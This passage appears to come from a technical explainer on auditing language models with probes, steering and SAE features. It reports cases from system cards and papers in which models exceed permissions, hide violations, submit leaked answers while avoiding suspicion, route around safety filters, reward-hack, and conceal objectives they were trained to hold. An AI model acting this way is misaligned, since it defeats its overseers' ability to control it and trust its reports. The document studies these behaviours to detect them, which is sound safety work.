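The simplest form of ablation, which sets the component along a direction to zero, can mislead. Suppose activations normally have a component of about 10 along the auditor's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is then ten standard deviations from anything the later layers usually receive, and the replies might change for that reason alone. She can avoid this by setting the component to its average value $m$:

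$$h \mapsto h-(h^\top\hat v-m)\,\hat v$$

This removes the differences between replies along $\hat v$ but keeps the activation close to its normal range.

### Five named traits

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tests steering in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, working as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools). One of the five traits it covers is deference, which has a direction named after it. The others are autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence and risk calibration, which here means a willingness to try new approaches, widen the task and tolerate uncertainty.

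For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a lot of the trait and the other a little, and ran the activations at the last token through an SAE. Yap then fit a ridge regression on the feature values and mapped its weights back through the SAE's decoder to get the steering direction. Yap trained nine SAEs at different points in the model and, for each trait, used the one whose features best separated the prompts.

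The test consisted of 50 scenarios in which the model could ask the user a question, search the web, run code, read a file or write one. Yap ran all 50 without steering and then under 35 combinations of vector, strength and position in the text, for a total of 1,800 runs. Without steering, the model made 67 tool calls, 78 per cent of which were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector with a multiplier of 2 cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

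The table gives the effects of all five vectors at that strength, as differences in means divided by the standard deviation.

| Vector added | Runs with no question to the user | Number of other tool calls | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
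| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask less, and none affected its own trait more than every other trait. Yap concludes that the five names mainly describe one tendency, to act alone rather than ask the user. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086, although most come from different layers, which makes them hard to compare. According to Yap, steering the model in several different directions leads to the same behaviour.

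Part of this result comes from how Yap measured the traits. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question to the user and as deferential if it contains at least one, so any vector that raises one score must lower the other by the same amount. Yap acknowledges this and relies on the measures in the last two columns, which do not count questions.

Another flaw is that a run counts as autonomous if the model uses no tools, which happened in 38 per cent of the unsteered runs. The effect would be 1.29 if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs contained no question and steering removed the questions from the other 23. The persistence and risk calibration vectors both reached that figure, but their effects on the number of other tool calls were small and not statistically significant. The model may simply have stopped using tools. When Yap raised the autonomy vector's multiplier to 5, the model made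 no tool calls in any run, which would give it a perfect autonomy score. The evidence for a shared tendency to act is therefore good for three of the vectors and weak for the other two.

### A deference vector that reduces deference

The deference vector points towards more deference, yet adding it cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.38 per scenario. Yap reports this as successful steering and does not explain why the effect is the opposite of what the name suggests.

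The prompts may explain this result. Yap defined deference as taking instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions. A model that takes an instruction literally may start work at once, whereas one that questions the task would ask first. Asking the user is a different kind of deference, so the name could fit the texts that produced the direction and still lead someone to predict the wrong behaviour. An auditor who had matched her probe to this direction and read only the label would have expected more questions.

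Another explanation is that any large enough change to the model's activations makes it produce fewer questions. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations, but Yap reports no such control. Yap also reports only positive multipliers. If the direction controls how often the model produces questions, subtracting it should produce more of them than usual, whereas a general disturbance would reduce them whether the direction was added or subtracted.

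Disturbance probably does not explain everything. After steering with the autonomy vector, the share of tool calls that ran code rose from 0 to 48 per cent. With the tool-use vector at a multiplier of 3, 88 per cent of tool calls were web searches. Random vectors seem unlikely to produce such distinct patterns, though only a test could rule this out.

### Equal fit, different effects

Yap compared a probe for risk calibration with one for tool use. Both used the same SAE at the same layer, and they fitted their labels almost equally well, explaining 0.795 and 0.792 of the variance in held-out prompts. Their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.017. Only the tool-use vector steered the model towards action, with an effect of 0.39 on the number of tool calls other than questions. Steering with the risk-calibration vector mostly suppressed tool use, and its best result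 on the same measure was 0.00. Yap concludes that the risk-calibration direction predicts behaviour without causing it.

The general point is sound, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast makes it seem. With 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error of each effect is about 0.2, so an effect of 0.39 is barely distinguishable from zero. The average number of search calls rose from 0.30 to 4.00, so an effect of 0.39 implies a standard deviation of about 9.5. A few runs with dozens of searches probably account for most of the increase.

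At a multiplier of 2, the table above gives 0.62 for tool use and 0.26 for risk calibration. The 0.26 is hard to reconcile with a best result of zero, and 50 scenarios are too few to firmly establish a gap of this size. Yap also did not ablate the risk-calibration direction, so it could still be necessary for cautious behaviour but unable to change behaviour on its own. Counting tool calls would also miss other kinds of risk-taking, such as answering with unwarranted confidence.

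Steering may also fail because the researcher applied it at the wrong point. When Yap added the autonomy vector only while the model wrote its output, nothing changed. Adding it only while the model processed the prompt gave an effect of 0.61. Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act before it writes anything. If the auditor added her honesty direction only to the reply's tokens and saw no change, she would need to try adding it to the prompt's tokens before concluding that the chatbot does not use the direction.

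### When the reading and the answer share a cause

A probe can closely track a model's answers even if those answers don't depend on the direction the probe reads. Role-play provides a test because it changes what a model asserts without retraining it. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used linear truth probes to test whether taking on a persona changes only the model's output or also what it represents as true. They give the example of a model playing Darwin in 1882 that denies all knowledge of DNA.

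*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a forum post from November, added an ablation. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. When given falsehoods believed at that time, the models called 3 to 6 per cent of them true without the persona and 41 to 89 per cent true with it. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction.

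If the answers had depended on the truth directions, removing those directions should have undone most of the persona's effect. Removing them reduced the effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods a model accepts from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction in that effect would still leave the model accepting about 57 per cent.

Ghosh then trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, so they statistically accounted for 67 to 88 per cent of the variation. Removing the probe's direction cut the persona's effect by 1 to 18 per cent. The simplest explanation is that the persona changes both the reading and the answer, mostly by separate routes. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from light additional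 training instead of a prompt.

Ghosh is more confident in the shift than in the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models could encode truth in a non-linear form that survives ablation, or other linear directions could have replaced the ablated ones. The direction a model uses may also change with the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, has a different direction depending on the persona, and that these differences go along with differences in how well probes and steering work. If Ghosh's truth directions came from the models' normal state, removing them might have missed part of what the models used to answer as the scholar.

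The result is a warning to the auditor about using probes to detect lies. A probe that reads "true" while the chatbot asserts a falsehood would normally suggest an honest mistake, but Ghosh's evidence suggests that a persona could produce the same reading. It also suggests that changing the reading would hardly change the assertion.

Ablations of smaller components support the same conclusion. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of two small models with transcoders, which are networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a few active features. They traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the most likely next token for any prompt. Removing the features that contributed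 only to the next token changed that token for every prompt but barely affected the score.

This separation partly follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. They removed features that the tracing had linked to one outcome and not the other, so the experiment mainly confirms that the tracing worked. The two sets of features also overlapped. For truthfulness, removing the shared features cut the probe's score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token for 67 per cent of prompts. Removing the features exclusive to the probe still affected the next token in 25 per cent of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features exclusive to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on anything.

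Measuring only the next token can also miss ways the model uses a direction. When a model processes a report that quotes a toxic message, the next word might be "removed" whether or not the model represents the toxicity, but such a representation could still affect a later sentence. The auditor should therefore measure whole replies, including replies to follow-up questions, before she decides that the chatbot does not need its honesty direction.

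### The best probe is not the best lever

If steering along a probe direction fails, the model may still use the concept along another direction, because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the one along which the concept changes the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this difference matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

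They constructed a continuous range of directions. With $\Delta\mu$ for the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ for the covariance within each group of texts, the range is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\lambda$ works like the penalty in ridge regression. A small $\lambda$ corrects for variation within each group, and a very large one gives the plain difference in means. The experiments used each direction as a probe and for steering, on truthfulness and on whether a review is positive.

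A comparison of steering directions is unfair if one of them simply disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how far each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities without and with steering. The researchers adjusted the strength of each push until $K$ was the same for all of them, then compared their effects on the concept.

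The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept at the main layer. Directions closer to the difference in means steered better, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. For positive reviews, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in means, but that gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering had the same form. These results apply to directions calculated by this formula, and a logistic probe trained on few examples could behave differently.

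The formula also provides a way to turn one kind of direction into the other. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that show the concept. The covariance of all the activations is then $\Sigma=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying the fully corrected probe $w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ by it gives

$$\Sigma w=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

which points along the difference in means. In the earlier example of candour and reply length, the probe direction was $(1,\tfrac14)$ and the variances were 1 and 4, so multiplying each coordinate by its variance gives back $(1,1)$. The auditor can calculate the difference in means directly from her labelled replies, but the conversion would help her if a colleague sent only the probe and a sample of ordinary activations.

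She should therefore steer with her difference-in-means vector, and treat a null result from her logistic probe as weak evidence that the chatbot does not use the concept. The effect of steering can also depend on which conversations she chooses. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions, the share of such replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where the models kept giving the same wrong answer. If the auditor tried her direction only on errors that the chatbot always conceals, she might see no effect.

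### Two unlike directions with the same effect

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows that two directions can match poorly and still do the same thing. Kazei asked small models factual questions, many about events after their training data ended, and the models either declined to answer or made something up. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei trained a probe to predict which the model would do and compared the probe's direction with that of SAE feature 2191, which was active on every refusal and 49 per cent of the wrong answers.

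The cosine between the feature and the probe was 0.16 or 0.25, depending on which questions Kazei used to train the probe. Chance in this 2,048-dimensional space is about 0.02, so both values are far higher, but the feature accounts for at most about 6 per cent of the probe direction's squared length. Kazei then added each direction at the last token of the prompt for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. Adding the probe direction raised the share of replies that opened like a refusal, typically with "As of my knowledge cutoff", from 10 to 97 per cent. Adding the feature's direction made such an opening the most likely one for all 30 questions, at about half the strength the probe direction needed.

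A low cosine between two directions does not prove that they play different causal roles. Two perpendicular directions can each lie at 45 degrees to a third, and if the model's output depends mainly on that third direction, both will have the same effect on the output. Two directions with a high cosine may also play different roles, because they could differ in the part that the later layers use.

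The effect on the opening word is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kazei pushed the activations after the model's last layer, where only a rescaling and the unembedding matrix remain. At that point, a direction that points towards the token "As" will make that token more likely almost by definition, much as Nadaf's reward test repeated the cosine measurement. Whole replies are a better test, and only about 30 per cent of them became real refusals. The rest began like refusals but went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the refusal's first word produced about the same refusal rate. Kazei concludes that the direction controls the opening, and that the model then generates the rest as it ordinarily would.

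In the same study, an SAE feature for words such as "sorry" was active on 97 per cent of the refusals, so ranking features by correlation would have placed it near the top. Pushing along it never produced an apologetic opening, even at strengths that were more than enough for feature 2191. Another probe separated refusals from made-up answers as well as any direction did but had the least causal effect. Kazei therefore could not have used accuracy to identify which directions would change the model's behaviour.

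### When the interventions themselves mislead

A strong push can change behaviour by damaging the model generally. Kazei tested three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels, all with the same length as the real direction. These had no such effect when the push was shorter than the activation, but at nearly twice the activation's length, one random direction also stopped many refusals. On Gemma 2 2B, very large pushes turned as many as 87 per cent of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes shorter than the activation turned 30 to 40 per cent into refusals along the real direction, and 3 to 20 per cent along random ones.

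It is not always clear which range a study used. Yap reports that the tool-use vector at a multiplier of 3 was 12.8 times the residual stream's "RMS norm". That is about 28 per cent of the activation's length if the term refers to the typical size of a single entry, but 12.8 times the activation's typical length if it refers to the whole vector.

Another check is to push both ways along the direction and compare the effects. Kazei found a direction that predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but pushing either way along it had similar effects, mostly on a few borderline questions, so the change probably came from the size of the push and not from the concept. The auditor should push both ways along her honesty direction and along random directions, adjusting the strengths so that every push disturbs neutral text equally. Sadeghi and Becker note that pushes matched this way can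 disrupt a particular task to different degrees, so she should also check that the chatbot can still write working code.

Ablation has the opposite weakness. It can miss a direction that the model uses, because backup pathways can make up for the loss. In the earlier example of honesty spread over four directions, the other three could make up for the one the auditor removed. Models can also compensate after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later layer often made up for part of the loss.

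Ghosh's figure of 0 to 13 per cent is therefore evidence that the persona's effect does not depend on those truth directions, but it does not show that the directions do nothing. The auditor could look for backup directions by following amnesic probing and removing directions until no linear probe can detect honesty. Each removal also deletes other information, so the auditor would need to compare any large effect with the effect of removing equally many directions for an unrelated property. Harding's check, that probes for other properties give almost the same predictions after the removal, also tests whether other information was lost.

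Interventions can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for activation patching, in which researchers replace part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ when the chatbot will admit its error and $-1$ when it will hide it, but no later layer reads this coordinate. A second coordinate is 0 in every normal reply, but would cause an admission if something raised it to 1. A researcher investigates the direction

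$$\hat v=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1)$$

A concealing reply has the activation $(-1,0)$ and an admitting reply has $(1,0)$, so their components along $\hat v$ are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. Giving the concealing reply the admitting reply's component means adding $\sqrt2\,\hat v=(1,1)$, which produces $(0,1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, so the chatbot admits its error. The component along $\hat v$ correlates with honesty and changing it changes the behaviour, but neither coordinate normally does both. Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect. Ablation doesn't expose the problem either, because removing $\hat v$ from the admitting reply gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, which also changes the second coordinate from its normal value of 0.

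In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it covers some explanations that everyone would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about the word "illusion". It does not affect the arithmetic above, which shows that such cases are possible but not how often they occur.

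A difference-in-means vector is less prone to this problem than a direction optimised for its effect on the output. In the example, the difference in means points only along the first coordinate, so adding it would have no effect, which is the correct result. If the auditor uses an optimised direction, she can look for the part that produces the effect and check whether ordinary replies vary along it. In the example they do not, because the second coordinate is 0 in all of them.

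## How is this evidence used in audits?

Suppose the auditor has found a probe that matches a human-named feature, has the results of her interventions, and must now report on the chatbot. She could use the match to decide what to investigate, flag conversations for review, or support a claim about what the chatbot believes or intends.

An auditor can use a weak match to decide what to investigate, because a wrong lead wastes only the time she spends checking it. If the right name is among the 200 best matches in a dictionary of 131,072 features, her search is about 650 times smaller, even if most of the 200 match only by chance. She doesn't need a match to flag conversations, because only the probe's error rates matter for that.

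A claim about a model's beliefs or intentions needs much more evidence than a match between a probe and a named feature. The match has to exceed a realistic null and persist when the texts behind it change, and the feature's name has to hold up against rival names. However high the cosine similarity is, the claim also needs evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Comparing a model before and after training

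Auditors often want to know how fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of texts, has changed a model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a search for the cause in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

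The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They then ran the original and the fine-tuned version on the same prompts and averaged the activations at the last token before the reply. They compared the change in the average with the decoder direction $d_i$ of each SAE feature:

$$\Delta=\mu_{\text{after}}-\mu_{\text{before}},\qquad s_i=\cos(\Delta,\,d_i)$$

$\Delta$ is a difference in means between two models that read the same texts, rather than between two sets of texts read by one model. The difference therefore cannot come from the wording of the prompts, but it can come from anything that fine-tuning changed.

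The researchers kept the 200 features with the highest cosines out of 131,072. They read the texts that activated these features and had Claude label each feature and rate its relevance to misalignment. They also steered with each feature on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. They used these results to pick ten features for each model. The cosines of the chosen features ranged from 0.079 to 0.134 in Llama and from 0.077 to 0.141 in Qwen.

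These matches are small. If the ten Llama features were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11 per cent of the squared length of $\Delta$. If we searched 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine with $\Delta$ above 0.077 in 5 per cent of searches. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, the same threshold is 0.083. All ten Llama features and about six of the Qwen features exceed these thresholds, but the thresholds would be higher if the random directions reflected the uneven spread of activations.

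A more informative control was a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The ten features grew more in the model fine-tuned on bad advice, but the researchers were surprised by how much they also grew in the good-advice model. Part of each match may therefore reflect fine-tuning on medical answers in general. Subtracting the good-advice model's average from the bad-advice model's, instead of subtracting the original model's, would remove much of this general effect.

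Steering gave better support to some of the feature names. Pushing Llama along an "evil persona" feature made it express a wish for a nuclear disaster, and pushing it along a "psychological manipulation" feature made it describe how it would control people. A "cruelty" feature in Qwen produced replies about enjoying the suffering of others. The "evil persona" feature ranked only eighth by cosine among Llama's ten, so investigating only the highest match would have missed it. Setting all ten features to zero at a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned replies but did not eliminate them.

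At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had already done a similar study on GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ranked features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts, rather than by cosine similarity. The two rankings can differ because a feature's decoder direction can point along $\Delta$ while its encoder keeps it inactive.

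They kept 1,000 candidates and steered GPT-4o with each one, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the replies became incoherent. Ten features remained. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", ranked 10th by rise in activity. The next three in their list, all related to sarcasm, ranked 89th, 31st and 55th, and another of the ten ranked 573rd. The ranking supplied the candidates, but steering was needed to identify these ten.

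Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A general disturbance to the model is unlikely to explain both results. Steering also helped to show that "misalignment" would have been too broad a name for either the toxic persona feature or a sarcasm feature. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas the sarcasm feature could produce factual errors.

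The toxic persona feature might also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the data was bad for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and were comparing a model before and after a brief, narrow round of training. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data instead of the prompts that revealed the behaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An auditor would have had to recognise them as important from only the texts that activated them.

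### Flagging conversations

Reward hacking is a natural target for an automatic alarm because AI agents produce far more text than people can read. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes a probe for it in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from simple synthetic code examples. To find out what the vector meant, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and not in ordinary use. Another was about a machine learning system that cheated at converting aerial images into maps by hiding information in the images.

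Neither text resembles the code that produced the vector, so the vector probably reflects more than a quirk of that code. But both texts describe cheating by someone else, so they support "gaming a measure" only as the name of a topic. A probe for that topic might also respond when a model reads about cheating or warns a user against it. The title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating needs evidence that the signal concerns the model's own conduct.

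Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It counted behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as reward hacking. It also reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning.

How far one can trust a flag depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the auditor monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are deceptive, with a probe that detects 80 per cent of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. She can expect

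$$10\times0.8=8\ \text{true flags},\qquad 9{,}990\times0.01\approx100\ \text{false flags}$$

Only about 7 per cent of the flagged conversations are deceptive. That share would be the same whatever she called the probe and however closely its direction matched a named one. If half of the 10,000 conversations were deceptive, as with reward hacking on those benchmarks, the same probe would produce 4,000 true flags and 50 false ones, so almost 99 per cent of the flags would be correct.

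Even the first result is useful for deciding what to read, since the auditor can find eight of the ten deceptive conversations by reviewing 108. But a flag is poor evidence that any one conversation is deceptive. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08 per cent. The auditor's 200 honest replies are too few to establish a rate that low. Even if the probe raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To establish a rate of 0.08 per cent, she would need about 3,700 honest conversations without a false alarm.

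If two monitors made their errors independently, adding a second one with the same error rates would reduce the 100 false flags to about one and leave six or seven true ones. But two probes that read the same activations probably make some of the same errors. For example, both might wrongly flag a conversation in which a user asks for advice about a lying colleague.

Anthropic combined internal monitoring with review while it trained its language model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking and used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE features for them. They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a calibration set. If the training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about one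 in a hundred of them even when nothing is wrong.

Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it eventually found. In another, a faulty setup had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic gives examples like these but no detection or false-alarm rates. It also says it never used the features directly as a training signal. Training a model to keep a feature inactive could make the feature useless for detecting a behaviour without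 changing the behaviour itself.

### Features active during a cover-up

The system card also uses features to support claims about what the model was doing. In the two most serious cases, both from transcripts of internal coding sessions, the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. Both involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

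In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It put code into a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It added a comment with an innocent explanation, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While it wrote and ran the code, features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active.

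In the other session, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted the leaked value, told nobody, and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. No worrying feature had been active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental.

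The main corroboration from inside the model came from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. In the configuration file case, it described a "cleanup to avoid detection". This evidence is only partly independent, because the verbalizer also uses the model's activations, and it can invent details. The model's behaviour is better evidence. In the database case, the model wrote in its reasoning that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which nearly establishes the concealment even without evidence from features.

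The features matter more in the configuration case, because the model gave another explanation in its written comment. But a feature for concealment might also be active because the model recognised that self-erasing code looks like malware, whatever the model's own purpose was. It would have helped to steer the model away from the feature and check whether it still erased its code, but the card reports no such test for either transcript.

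A third episode shows that a feature's label can be ambiguous. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, so the model left a place where the user could add it later. Features labeled as policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

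The names could also mislead someone trying to predict behaviour, as the deference vector did. In one session, the model searched another program's memory for login credentials it didn't have. Pushing the model away from a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made it use ordinary means instead. Pushing it towards the feature also made it search less often, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate push towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour and a stronger push reduced it.

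Anthropic suggests that these features encode both the forbidden act and a negative attitude towards it. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all unpleasant and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine of 0.13. The card does not include the cosine expected by chance. The steering result is stronger evidence. It also complicates the advice to push both ways along a direction, because both pushes can have similar effects on a single count, such as the number of credential searches, while producing different kinds of replies.

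### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, a month after the system card, Anthropic researchers published the method behind the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

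$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

The finished systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations. The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both models on summaries Claude had written and penalising large departures from that starting point.

When a language model writes the descriptions, an auditor doesn't need a list of names, so she doesn't have to worry that the right one is missing. But she also loses the simple null. With a library, she can use the number of entries to calculate the best match expected by chance. She can't do this with a language model because she can't count the descriptions it might have written.

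The method has worked well for finding things to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The verbalizer's explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

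They also used the method to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the replies in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation described a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of its 50 explanations was judged to do so. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 per cent of them.

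On 10 of 16 evaluations, this method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 1 to 14 per cent, so a result of 6 per cent on an evaluation would not be clearly above it.

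Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should affect such a belief, and checked whether the measure followed:

- They compared evaluations with real use, which generally gave lower rates.
- They steered towards and away from test awareness, using a direction from contrasting prompts. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, the measure rose and fell as expected.
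- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The steering check is the least independent of these. The verbalizer might describe the direction that the researchers added, whether or not the model would have used it. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem, but a prompt that looks less like an exam question should lead to fewer mentions of exams even if the model represents only the prompt's style and draws no conclusion about its situation.

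A separate experiment tested whether the model uses what the verbalizer describes. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's explanations for one token, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. This is good evidence that the model used information about the reward, although the researchers warn that small changes to the prompt alter the original behaviour.

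The causal evidence on test awareness comes from an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic steered the model away from three directions related to evaluation and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on deception. It measured awareness differently for this model, by individual turns in a conversation. Signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, appeared in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits, while unspoken awareness appeared in about 0.3 per cent of its turns in Claude Code. A difference-in-means probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the two measured partly different things.

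Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more often true. These tests cover only statements that one can check against the text, so the error rate for statements about the model's beliefs is unknown. The researchers also warn that a measured awareness of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, measured awareness was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test.

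In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Tracing which features influenced the answer showed that the model had relied mainly on a value it had calculated before it used the tool. Someone who had checked only for a "deception" signal might have reported a deliberate lie.

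### Models with planted objectives

A better test of auditing methods is to give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors who don't know it can find it. The organisers know the objective, so they can count successes. If they include harmless models, they can count false accusations too.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal this, then asked several teams to investigate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that several teams found the objective, but that success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the one team without access failed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt at the same task by an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent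 of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise to compare tools. The audited model had been trained on invented documents about a study that listed 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained further to act on 47 of them. An agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases; finding a preference for chocolate was not enough.

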